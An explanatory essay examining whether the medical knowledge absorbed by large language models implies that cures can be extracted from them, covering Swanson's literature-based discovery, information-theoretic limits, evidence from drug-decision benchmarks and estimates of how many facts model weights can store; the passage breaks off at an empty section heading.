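# Does the knowledge in a trained AI model mean that a cure for a disease can be found in it?

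## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on more writing than any doctor could read in a lifetime, including much of the published medical literature. Some people infer that such models must already contain cures for diseases, scattered across facts that nobody has put together, and that enough computing power and the right questions would reveal these cures.

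Much of the interest in this idea comes from a question about why it had not happened yet. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, asked the head of the AI company Anthropic what to make of models that had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure in it. He later posted the question on Twitter, as Noah Carl recounts in the magazine *Aporia*. In February 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok repeated it in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, and recalled his own quip from 2023: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He now found this "less clear", and added that according to Patel nobody had offered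 a good answer.

The exchange mixes two claims, one much stronger than the other. The strong claim is that the knowledge in a model's weights (the numbers set by training) implies that a cure for a given disease can be extracted from the model with enough compute and questioning. The weak claim is that some undiscovered treatments can be extracted from some models with a feasible amount of both. Read literally, Tabarrok's quip requires only something like the weak claim, that some model contains a connection nobody had asked for.

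Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that 10 gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, as The Independent reported. According to Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, Larry Ellison of Oracle suggested that a huge investment in data centres could lead to a cancer vaccine, devised within 48 hours. Both men treated computing power as the missing ingredient, but neither said that the weights of today's models already contain the answer, and Altman qualified his claim with a "maybe". The news outlet Transformer countered in 2026 that the world's AI data centres already draw an estimated 30 gigawatts while more than 188,000 people die of cancer every week. That comparison is weak evidence against the two men's claims, because most of those data centres' computing power is used for other work.

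### From weights to answers

A large model has billions of weights, which are numbers that determine how it responds to any input. They don't look anything like the text of a journal. During training, a program compares the model's guess at the next word of a text with the actual next word, then adjusts the weights to make the guess slightly better. It repeats this a huge number of times. After training, the weights normally stay the same, whatever users type.

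The prompt is the text a user supplies. The model uses the prompt and its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In Amodei's example, nearly all of the probability after "two plus two equals" falls on "four". Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Many recent models also generate intermediate text before they answer, in which they try out steps and go back over them. People call this the model's thinking. It uses the same token-by-token process and requires extra compute.

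On the *Grant Sanderson* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson compared the way a model generates text to a person in a locked box who receives a slip of paper, predicts what comes next, and forgets everything before the next slip arrives. The person might never have chosen to write the essay that results. Sanderson suspected that this process works against discovery, because a link between two distant fields is an unlikely continuation, and a model working in the context of one field tends to stay in that field. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, was less worried about the mechanism. He thought that training on problems that can only be solved by joining two fields would teach a model to make such links, however it generates text.

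Storing a fact is different from being able to do something. A model trained on thousands of copies of "two plus two equals four" can reproduce the phrase without doing any arithmetic. The sum of two particular twenty-digit numbers almost certainly never appeared in its training data, so the model can give that sum reliably only if its weights carry out some procedure. Amodei's reply to Patel depended on this distinction. He thought that biology, unlike physics, rewards knowing a great many things, and that the models of 2023 had that knowledge but lacked the skill to put it together, though he judged them "on the cusp" of it.

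A model can also have a skill only weakly. Amodei described how, as models learn addition, the probability of the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand long before they get the sum right in ordinary use. A latent capability is something a model doesn't do in ordinary use but could do given some input or after light further training. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show a capability it has, such as a better prompt, tools like a search engine, repeated attempts or further training. With his quip, Tabarrok was in effect attributing the failure in 2023 to elicitation.

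The strong claim is trivially true in one sense, because a model gives some probability, however tiny, to practically every sequence of words. The description of any cure that fits on a page therefore has some chance of coming out. The same is true of a machine that strikes typewriter keys at random, but nobody would say that the typewriter contains the cure. With 27 keys, its chance of producing a given 50-character sentence is less than one in 10^71. "Enough compute" therefore has to mean an amount that someone could pay for, and the search has to end with a person knowing which outputs to believe.

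### What counts as a cure

Patel gave his favourite example of a missed connection in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 interview with the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. A man noticed that a lack of magnesium affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and he proposed magnesium supplements, which Patel said "cured a lot of migraines". The observation by itself yielded a hypothesis, which is a statement that may be true or false. A drug candidate is a substance that someone has chosen to test. A treatment is an intervention that has helped patients in trials. A cure makes the disease go away, and the disease does not return when the treatment stops.

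A promising drug candidate is still far from a cure. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. Phase 1 trials test safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and about 33% move on. Phase 3 trials test the drug in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25% to 30% get through. Together, these rates mean that about six or seven of every hundred candidates that enter Phase 1 complete Phase 3 successfully, and those still need FDA approval. The rates are averages over drugs of every origin, so a model's suggestions might do better or worse. But if past rates are a guide, a promising candidate from a model is more likely to fail than to work.

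Anyone who makes the strong claim about "a cure for cancer" has to say which disease they mean. Transformer points out that cancer is a name for more than 200 diseases, which affect different cells and parts of the body. Some illnesses, such as cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia, have a single molecular cause, but most cancers do not. A tumour can also send chemical signals that prepare other organs for its cells before any have spread. A model might hold what is needed to cure one leukaemia and nothing useful about pancreatic tumours.

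### Six conditions

For someone to find a cure for a named disease in a particular model, six things must hold.

1. The cure is possible: some intervention would end the disease. This fails if the disease destroys tissue that nothing can restore.
2. It is recorded, meaning that the evidence people have written down singles out this intervention from its rivals. This fails if nobody ever made the decisive measurement.
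3. The evidence is stored in the model's weights. This fails if the crucial result sits in a laboratory notebook that never became training data, or if training left no usable trace of it.
4. The answer is derivable, in that the model can reason from the stored evidence to the cure. This fails if the chain of inference is beyond the model's skill even when it has every fact.
5. The answer is reachable, so that some search arrives at it at a bearable cost. This fails if the model would get there only after more questions and attempts than anyone can afford.
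6. It is recognisable: someone can tell that the answer is right. This fails if the cure comes out as one of ten thousand equally persuasive suggestions and nobody can test them all.

People disagree most about how much the record contains. The hopeful view is that, with the right insight, people might learn far more from data they already have. Patel called this the "deductive overhang" when talking to the mathematician Terence Tao in March 2026. Tao gave an example in which researchers used existing papers to work out something nobody had recorded, which was how often scientists read the papers they cite. They counted how often a typing error in one reference turned up again in later papers, a sign that the later authors had copied the reference without checking it.

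Such tricks work when the unknown quantity has affected something that people recorded, and Transformer describes cases in cancer research where it has not. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows an evolving tumour at only one moment. Researchers can watch a tissue culture over time, but it is a poor copy of a body. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky similarly argues in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* (2026) that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

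Recognition is the condition that enthusiasts mention least. Tao told Patel that AI can now produce thousands of theories for a scientific problem, some good and many terrible, and that journals are already struggling with the number of AI-generated submissions. He said scientists can debate a single paper and reach agreement within a few years, but they can't do this for a thousand new papers every day. If a model proposed the right cure among thousands of other theories, it would meet the first five conditions, but patients wouldn't benefit unless someone recognized the cure.

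The inference from knowledge to cures looks weak against this list. The fact that a model has absorbed the medical literature bears directly on only one condition, that the evidence is stored. Whether a cure is possible depends on the body, and whether the record is enough to identify it depends on past research. The other three conditions concern how well the model reasons, the resources a search needs and the means of testing. The strong claim needs all six to hold for the disease it names, and it wrongly says that they follow from the model's knowledge.

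The weak claim is much easier to satisfy because the six conditions, with "treatment" in place of "cure", need to hold only for at least one disease and at least one model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each condition has a 90% chance of holding for a given disease once the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9^6, or 53%; if each chance is 70%, it is 12%. Now suppose the combined chance is only 1% for each of 200 diseases and the cases are independent. The chance of success for at least one disease is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Real cases are not independent, since a model that reasons badly about one disease probably reasons badly about others, and this lowers the 87%. Even so, one can consistently doubt the strong claim for every disease on the list and think the weak claim likely.

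The replies that Patel collected differ on which condition fails. Amodei blamed the models' skill, so in his view the answers were stored but the models could not yet derive them. Alexander blamed the search, and denied that people do any better. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", he said, yet hardly anyone notices that they share a root until they read it in a dictionary, after which it seems obvious. A connection like this is easy to check but hard to find, because it has to be picked out of a vast number of possible pairings.

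Patel objected that people sometimes manage it. David Anthony, who wrote *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*, inferred from shared words for "wheel" and "horse" that the speakers of many Indian and European languages had common linguistic ancestors, about a decade before genetic evidence supported him. Alexander answered that Anthony had thought about the matter for years and probably had a lucky moment, as is usual in discovery. If Alexander is right, a model's failure to offer a cure unprompted is weak evidence about what information it contains, and containing all the facts is little reason to expect it to produce one.

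Kokotajlo thought that hardly anyone had tried to get a model to link distantly related facts. He said that ordinary training does not reward models for this, and that few people had built software around a model to make it look for such links. *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, proposes roughly this kind of software, which would run a background search through pairs of ideas and use a lot of computation.

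Patel's premise no longer holds in some fields. By June 2026 he was telling Sanderson that he was "totally moving the goalpost", because an AI had found a counterexample to a famous conjecture in geometry, the kind of discovery he had once complained that AI wasn't making. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI proofs of much harder problems followed within months, including one of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Models now also find serious security weaknesses in software that expert reviewers had missed.

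By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Success in mathematics carries over to medicine only in part. A proof follows from axioms and theorems that are already written down, so a mathematician seldom needs new measurements, and a computer can check the finished proof. A proposed cancer drug may depend on a fact about tumours that no one has observed, and if the test is whether patients stay in remission for five years, the trial will take at least that long.

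## Whether the recorded evidence singles out a cure

### Whether a cure must exist

Nobody can find a cure in the medical record if physics rules one out. The physicist David Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, gave a general argument that implies most diseases should be curable. He describes the world in terms of tasks. A task pairs each starting state with the end states that would count as success. Curing a disease is a task that starts with a sick body and ends with a healthy one. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and stay able to perform it again.

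Suppose a task is possible in this sense but something prevents it. If the obstacle is ignorance or a lack of money, more knowledge or wealth would remove it. Otherwise, the obstacle would defeat every attempt, whatever anyone knew. But then the fact that every attempt fails would itself be a law of nature forbidding the task, which contradicts the assumption that the task is possible. Deutsch concludes that people with the right knowledge could do anything the laws of nature don't forbid.

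Much of the argument's force comes from Deutsch's broad definition of a law, which includes emergent laws. These hold for large systems and may not follow from the physics of their particles. If some fact about ageing brains prevented any treatment from ever working, he would call it a law of nature and the disease would be incurable. So the argument can't show that any particular disease has a cure. It does mean that people who say a disease is incurable in principle have to name the law that forbids a cure, which nobody can do for most diseases. Deutsch lists even immortality among the questions that people have so far argued about from intuition.

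Some damage may be impossible to undo. In his framework, a task can be possible while its reverse is impossible. Suppose a dementia destroys the connections between brain cells that held a patient's memories, and two patients with different memories end up with brains in exactly the same damaged state. No procedure that works only on the damaged brain could give each patient back their own memories, because nothing in the brain distinguishes the two patients. A treatment could still stop the disease and perhaps grow new cells. How much real brains lose in this way is an open question.

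A cure may also be physically possible when nobody has the means to make it. Physics may allow a machine that repairs cells one at a time, but nobody could build one in time for a patient with six months to live. The reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quote a version of the argument from his 2011 book that covers any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources". Under that version, whether a cure is possible can depend on the year and the budget.

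The argument also leaves open where the right knowledge will come from. In the same book, Deutsch says that people guess theories and use experience mainly to choose between the guesses, rather than deriving theories from experience. If he is right, perhaps nobody has yet guessed the theory behind a cure or made the observation that would pick it out. His optimism about cures in general is therefore not evidence that existing papers identify any of them.

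### Links that nobody had noticed

Better evidence comes from treatments that someone did find in print. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" in the 1980s for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn. Drawing such a conclusion is different from finding a forgotten paper. *Untangling Text Data Mining* points out that retrieving a document with a search engine is not a discovery, since the document's author already knew what was in it.

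Swanson (1986) set out his first case in *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. It concerned Raynaud's, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He began with articles about Raynaud's, a few of which reported that patients had unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. According to *EpiphaNet*, he then searched for titles about these properties of blood that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes another link. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, tend to clump together in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping. Swanson put these findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

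The pattern is that A changes B and B plays a part in C, so A may change C. Specialists had missed the link because researchers who studied fish oil and those who studied Raynaud's did not read each other's work. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, looked for pairs of literatures that don't cite each other and that no third article cites together. A link found this way is still a hypothesis. If thick blood were a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, thinning it might not help the patient.

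In 1988 Swanson proposed that magnesium might prevent migraines, the example that Patel later used. This time he had eleven links between the two. For instance, stress can bring on a migraine and make the body lose magnesium. Drugs that block calcium channels prevent some migraines, and magnesium blocks the same channels naturally. Magnesium also inhibits spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity across the surface of the brain that researchers had connected with migraine.

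Later trials were encouraging but mixed. In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues compared fish oil with olive oil in 32 people with Raynaud's. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not for those whose Raynaud's came from another illness. In 1996 Peikert and colleagues gave 81 migraine patients either magnesium or a placebo, and by the last weeks of treatment attacks had fallen by about 42% with magnesium and 16% with the placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit from magnesium in a separate trial that year. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* credits clinical trials with validating Swanson's hypotheses, which overstates the evidence. Of the works it cites, Gordon and Lindsay (1996) repeated his analysis of the literature and Gallai and colleagues (1992) measured magnesium levels in patients, but neither tested a treatment. At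 best, Swanson found two treatments that help some patients but do not cure them.

His method is also less selective than it looks in the finished story. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms from 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, the main index of medical articles, linking two terms whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. The network had about 10.9 million links, or roughly 190 per term. Because a common term such as "blood" is linked to so many others, almost any two terms are connected in two steps. Wren found that unnoticed links are "extraordinarily abundant" and that the hard part is knowing which ones matter.

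Wren tried to rank possible links by how much more often two terms appear together than chance would predict. If two unrelated terms each appear in 10% of records, both should appear in 1%, and a higher figure suggests a connection. In one version, he scored a two-step link by its weaker step, since the whole link can be no stronger than that. In his rankings, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. He used records up to 2003 and mixed known links with new ones, so the test does not show what someone could have found in 1986.

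*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports a fairer test, which used only records from before 1986. Without filtering, the program followed 1,852 linking terms, of which 8% were useful, and ranked fish oil 141st. With the best filters, it ranked fish oil 45th. That would be a good start for a laboratory that could test 50 substances, but the program did not single out fish oil from the records.

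The essay *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists other forms of undiscovered public knowledge. Someone may have refuted a popular hypothesis in a paper that its supporters never read. Several weak, independent tests may add up to strong evidence, but nobody has combined them. A model that has read everything should have an advantage over specialists in such cases, because the only problem is that the evidence is scattered.

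### A drug on the pharmacy shelf

ponder's *The cure for his rare disease was hiding in plain sight* recounts how the physician David Fajgenbaum nearly died of Castleman disease, in which an overactive immune system damages the body's own organs, before he learned that his local pharmacy already stocked a treatment. Doctors were already giving the drug, sirolimus, to kidney transplant patients to prevent organ rejection. Fajgenbaum began taking it in 2014 and has been in remission for years. Sirolimus is a treatment for him rather than a cure, in the sense that he could not stop taking it.

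Fajgenbaum could not have found the answer from published papers alone, although people often tell his story as proof that cures are already there to be found in the literature. He analysed samples of his own blood from before a relapse and found signs of overactive immune cells and a high level of a protein that makes blood vessels grow. Both pointed to a signalling pathway called mTOR, and the literature already showed that sirolimus blocks it. A model trained on every published paper would have had information about what sirolimus does but not about what was in his blood.

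Some people in the drug industry think there are many more such finds to make. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D* uses the term "insight overhang" for the gap between what people could deduce from existing knowledge and what they have deduced. Elicit, which sells AI research tools to drug companies, says the idea is common among the industry's scientists and bases its account on more than 500 conversations. In one example, a drug fails in a Phase 2 trial. Researchers could check whether the drug reached its target and whether the target did what they expected, then use the answers in another programme. The findings may be held in different departments, so nobody is well placed to connect them.

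Elicit compares this overhang with the one in computer security, where Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for safety. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program's source code is a complete record of what the program will do, so a good enough reader can find every flaw in it. We have no such record of how a patient's body works. Elicit's overhang also includes each company's private data, which a public model wasn't trained on, so the facts needed to identify a cure could be in a company's files but not in the model.

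Reading old data in a new way can still reveal patterns in it that nobody knew to look for. In an essay on AI and biomedical discovery, Reis-Filho and Chang describe a model that learned to recognise a type of breast cancer from the loss of a gene called CDH1. The model flagged some tumours in which the gene had none of the expected mutations. These looked like mistakes, but many of the tumours had lost the gene's function in other ways, such as through chemical marks on the DNA that switch the gene off.

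### The data-processing inequality

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much a better reading of the evidence could reveal. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if X and Y are unrelated.

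Now treat the identity of the cure as an unknown. Suppose that a model's outputs depend on the cure only through its weights, and that the weights depend on it only through the training data. The data-processing inequality then gives:

I(cure; output) ≤ I(cure; weights) ≤ I(cure; data)

Processing the data can't add information about the cure that the data didn't contain. Training the model and generating an answer from it can each lose some of what the data did contain. Randomness in sampling can't add any information about the cure either, because the random draws have nothing to do with the disease.

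The proof is short. Add up what the data and the weights together reveal about the cure, starting once with the data and once with the weights:

I(cure; data) + I(cure; weights | data) = I(cure; weights) + I(cure; data | weights)

The vertical bar means "once we already know". Someone who has all the data learns nothing more about the cure from the weights, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(cure; weights) cannot be larger than I(cure; data). The same reasoning applied to the weights and the outputs shows that I(cure; outputs) cannot be larger than I(cure; weights). Wren's weakest-link rule rests on a similar idea, but he adopted the rule as a way to score links and did not derive it.

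If two drugs fit every published observation equally well but only one of them works, a model trained on those observations can do no better than chance at choosing between them. No increase in the model's size, its running time or the number of answers it generates would change this. A doctor can find out which drug works by giving each one to some patients.

That doctor has broken the chain, because the result of a new experiment depends on the cure directly, without passing through the training data. Looked-up data can also break the chain, such as when a model looks up a paper published after its training or a user pastes a patient's blood tests into the prompt. The model is then limited by what the training data and the new evidence contain together. A model with access to a laboratory might find a cure that its weights alone could never identify, but this would not support the strong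 claim, which is about what the weights already imply.

The inequality places no limit on how useful deduction can be, because it ignores how much computation deduction takes. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to identify them, since no other pair of primes gives that product. But nobody has enough computing power to find the pair for a 600-digit product. A program that found them would add no information in this technical sense, but would still tell people something they did not know. Similarly, the evidence about fish oil was already in the data when Swanson drew his conclusion from it.

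The laws of physics are in the training data too, but a model could not use them alone to calculate what every drug does to a body. It would also need to know what the body contains. Transformer notes that researchers can describe the atmosphere with equations, whereas nobody can list everything in a human body, let alone say what each part does. Even AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned to do so from structures that biologists had spent about 50 years determining, not from first principles.

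### How much evidence it takes to pick one drug

The number of bits needed to identify a cure depends on how many candidates there are. Doctors have roughly 4,000 approved drugs. If exactly one of them is the cure and all are equally likely at first, identifying it takes log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits. If the cure is a combination of two drugs, there are about 8 million possible pairs, and identifying the right one takes about 23 bits. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, and identifying one of those takes about 199 bits.

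Even 199 bits is less information than a computer uses to store this sentence. The medical literature contains far more, but nearly all of it is about something else. Twenty bits of relevant evidence would be more than enough to pick out one approved drug, but would leave about 10^54 of the 10^60 molecules as candidates. If 10^40 of the molecules would cure the disease, finding one would take only about 66 bits.

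Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose again that 4,000 drugs start out equally likely to be the cure, and that the published evidence is 100 times more probable if one particular drug is the cure than if any given rival is. Most researchers would consider this strong evidence. That drug then has 100 units of weight and its 3,999 rivals have one unit each, so its probability is 100 / (100 + 3,999), or 2.4%. It is the clear favourite, but there is still a 97.6% chance that the cure is one of its rivals.

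| Strength of evidence against each rival | With 4,000 candidates | With 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 2.4% | 72% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 71% | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

If two independent findings each favor a hypothesis by 100 to 1, together they favor it by 10,000 to 1. This is the best mathematical case for a model that reads everything, since it could combine findings that no specialist has seen together. The odds multiply this way only if the findings are independent, and ten studies that share a flaw may provide little more evidence than one.

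The assumption of equal starting odds is too pessimistic for well-understood diseases. If pharmacologists know enough to rule out all but 40 drugs, the same 100 to 1 evidence raises the right one's probability to 72%. Fajgenbaum's blood tests helped him in this way, by pointing to one pathway and so to the few drugs that act on it. The assumption is also too optimistic in one respect, because it implies that one of the 4,000 drugs is the cure. Suppose there is an even chance at the start that none of them is, and the evidence also favours the right drug 100 to 1 over this possibility. The right drug's probability after the evidence is then 1.2% instead of 2.4%.

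### Twenty decisions made again

Calculations like these need numbers that nobody has for a real disease. We can also test how much can be concluded from the record by asking whether a better reader would have made a past decision differently. Reis-Filho and Chang gave 20 important decisions from the history of drug development to two teams of AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. The agents could use only the evidence available at the time of each decision. According to Reletter's *Liang's AIxBIO foundry*, one team ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on ChatGPT-5.3, and the agents acted as executives of drug companies.

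In some cases the agents made better decisions than the companies had. In others they repeated the original failure because, as Reis-Filho and Chang explain, the evidence needed for the right choice did not exist yet. The models stayed essentially the same throughout, but their conclusions changed as the evidence grew. In the title of his first account of the test, Chang wrote that the teams "Agreed With Each Other More Than With Reality". The teams may have reasoned well from the same incomplete record, or their models may have shared the same bad habits. Either would often lead them to the same wrong answer, so we can't tell from the agreement alone which explanation is right.

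Both models were trained on text written long after some of these decisions, including one from June 2012, so their successes may reflect information about the outcomes. A rule limiting the evidence they could use would not remove that information. The repeated failures are harder to explain this way, because information about the outcomes should have helped the models avoid them.

Forecasts of unfinished trials avoid this problem. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT predicted no significant benefit from del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. Novartis's chief executive had expected the drug's annual sales to peak at $5 billion. The trial missed its goal in September. By Beasley's count, five of BioinvestGPT's six forecasts were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time,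 so this is modest evidence that the recorded evidence contained information that investors had missed. Predicting that one drug will fail is also much easier than choosing the right drug from thousands.

Simulations allow a cleaner test because their builders know the truth. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) tested 24 models on nearly 3,500 tasks at a fictional drug company. When analysing messy trial records, the best agents came within 6% of a reference method that took account of how the data arose. They did worse when they had to run a whole drug programme and decide which evidence to pay for and when to stop. The best agent achieved 48% of the value that a decision-maker with perfect knowledge would have achieved, compared with 58% for a developer following simple fixed rules. In these tests, the models could already extract most of the available information from a finished trial, but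 they were much weaker at choosing what to find out next.

### What the record lacks

Some evidence never becomes public. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* separates neglected papers, which someone could still recover, from knowledge that is lost, knowledge that companies keep private, and skills that people learn by practice and cannot write down. Failures are especially likely to stay private. According to McKinsey's *The biological inflection point*, some companies hold data on millions of molecules that they know don't work, and such data is almost never published.

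When failed trials go unpublished, the published successes are misleading. Suppose 20 teams test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. There is a 64% chance that at least one team gets a positive result. If journals publish only the positive results, the drug will appear to work, even though the full set of 20 results is about what chance predicts. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the FDA's files. About 94% of the published trials looked positive, but by the FDA's analysis only 51% of all registered trials were. A model trained on the journals learns the inflated success rate, unless its training data also includes the FDA's files or the comparison itself.

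Published evidence can also be wrong. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, a set of test questions based on past errors of reasoning, includes a case about the time of day when cancer patients receive immunotherapy. In 2021, Qian and colleagues reported that patients who had infusions earlier in the day lived longer. Many similar studies followed, and researchers planned at least 13 randomised trials. The first of these reported a benefit in 2026 but was later retracted. One likely problem with the earlier studies is that patients who live near the hospital tend to get earlier appointments and also have easier access to all kinds of care. In one analysis, the benefit disappeared when the cut-off for an early infusion moved from 3:48 to 3:18 p.m.

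A careful reader can catch some of these errors because the papers describe their methods. Elicit reports that its research agent spotted the problems with distance and with the cut-off. The company wrote the test and used other AI models to mark the answers, so its scores are not a neutral measure. But even a perfect critic can only reject bad evidence. If the studies on timing can't separate the effect of the time of day from the effect of living nearby, the question stays open until someone randomly assigns patients to morning or afternoon.

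Many medical questions have this form. Reis-Filho and Chang give the example of a biological marker that is common in patients who die early. The marker may drive the disease, it may be a by-product of something else, or doctors may treat patients who have it differently. All three explanations can produce the same records. More records of the same kind would not show which one is correct, because the explanations differ in what would happen if someone changed the marker.

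The Duchenne muscular dystrophy case in *BioDecisionBench* shows how serious the consequences of a wrong guess can be. Children with this disease lack a working form of the muscle protein dystrophin. A gene therapy made their cells produce a shortened version, which animal studies had linked to healthier muscle, but only in young animals with mild disease. In 2023, Peter Marks, a senior official at the FDA, overruled the agency's reviewers and granted accelerated approval based on such evidence. The therapy then missed the main goal of its trial, and two people who had taken it died of liver failure.

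Finally, some biology has never been measured. Reis-Filho and Chang describe a study of small-cell lung cancer that measured fragments of tumour DNA in patients' blood. The amount before treatment did not predict who would respond to chemotherapy. After one round of treatment, it had fallen by more than half in every patient who responded. If the researchers had taken only the first blood sample, no analysis of their data would have revealed this pattern.

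Old laboratory records may fill some of these gaps, but the chemist Derek Lowe, whom Transformer quotes, doubts that anyone can clean them up and sort them. Researchers kept many of them in paper notebooks or on floppy disks and often left out details that would matter now. Other measurements take a fixed amount of time, no matter how clever the people or machines making them are. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Researchers who need that measurement to choose between two treatments for ageing have to wait for the animals to grow old.

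## What the weights store and how much of it can be recalled

Even if the published record singles out a treatment, a model working without a search engine can use only what training left in its weights. The weights may hold no usable trace of a crucial finding, or they may hold a trace that the model fails to turn into an answer. Users can't easily tell these failures apart, because both result in a wrong answer or none. The difference matters for the strong claim because a better question might bring out the finding, but only if the weights hold it.

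### How much one weight can hold

Researchers measure storage with invented data because nobody knows how many bits of fact a real encyclopedia contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. A choice among 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, to record, and all five details together take about 47 bits. The researchers trained models on sentences that stated these facts, then used the models' accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the weights could be storing.

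Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in the training text. With 100 repetitions, this fell to 1 bit. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers enlarged the dataset until the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice as many binary digits raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*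 (2026), gave about 0.8 bits per weight, so the result depends a good deal on the set-up.

Patel's remark that models have memorised basically the entire corpus of human knowledge does not fit any of these figures if taken literally. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. When they trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more text, the models memorised less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns.

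### Room for the medical literature

The medical literature is much smaller than a model's training text. PubMed, a public database, lists roughly 40 million articles. If each had 4,000 words, which is generous because many are short, they would total 160 billion words. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that the 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At the same density, the medical literature would contain less than about 110 billion bits.

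The number of weights needed to hold 110 billion bits depends on how the model is trained. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of one part useful text to seven parts junk. With each fact repeated 100 times, these models held only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the junk.

| Training conditions | Bits of useful fact per weight | Weights needed for 110 billion bits |
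|---|---|---|
| 1,000 repetitions, no junk | 2 | 55 billion |
| 100 repetitions, no junk | 1 | 110 billion |
| 100 repetitions, seven parts junk to one part useful | 0.05 | 2.2 trillion |

The companies behind the leading models don't publish how many weights those models have. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the numbers by asking 201 models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Among models of known size, each tenfold increase in weights adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Based on this relationship, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has an estimated 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range of 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion.

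A model of that size probably has room for the medical literature, even in the table's worst case, although little might be left for everything else. Research papers may be much denser in facts than textbooks. If they were ten times as dense, a model would need at most 1.1 trillion weights under the conditions without junk, but 22 trillion under those with junk. Developers can reduce the loss from junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker at the start of every useful passage, similar to a web address that identifies a page as coming from Wikipedia, the loss fell from twentyfold to twofold.

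Lack of repetition is a more serious problem than lack of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a single pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States a thousand times. A measurement reported in one 1987 paper and never repeated in a review would appear only once per pass. The figures of 1 and 2 bits per weight come from facts that appeared 100 or 1,000 times in training, so they are weak evidence of how well a model stores a fact that appeared only a few times.

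### Encoded facts that a model fails to recall

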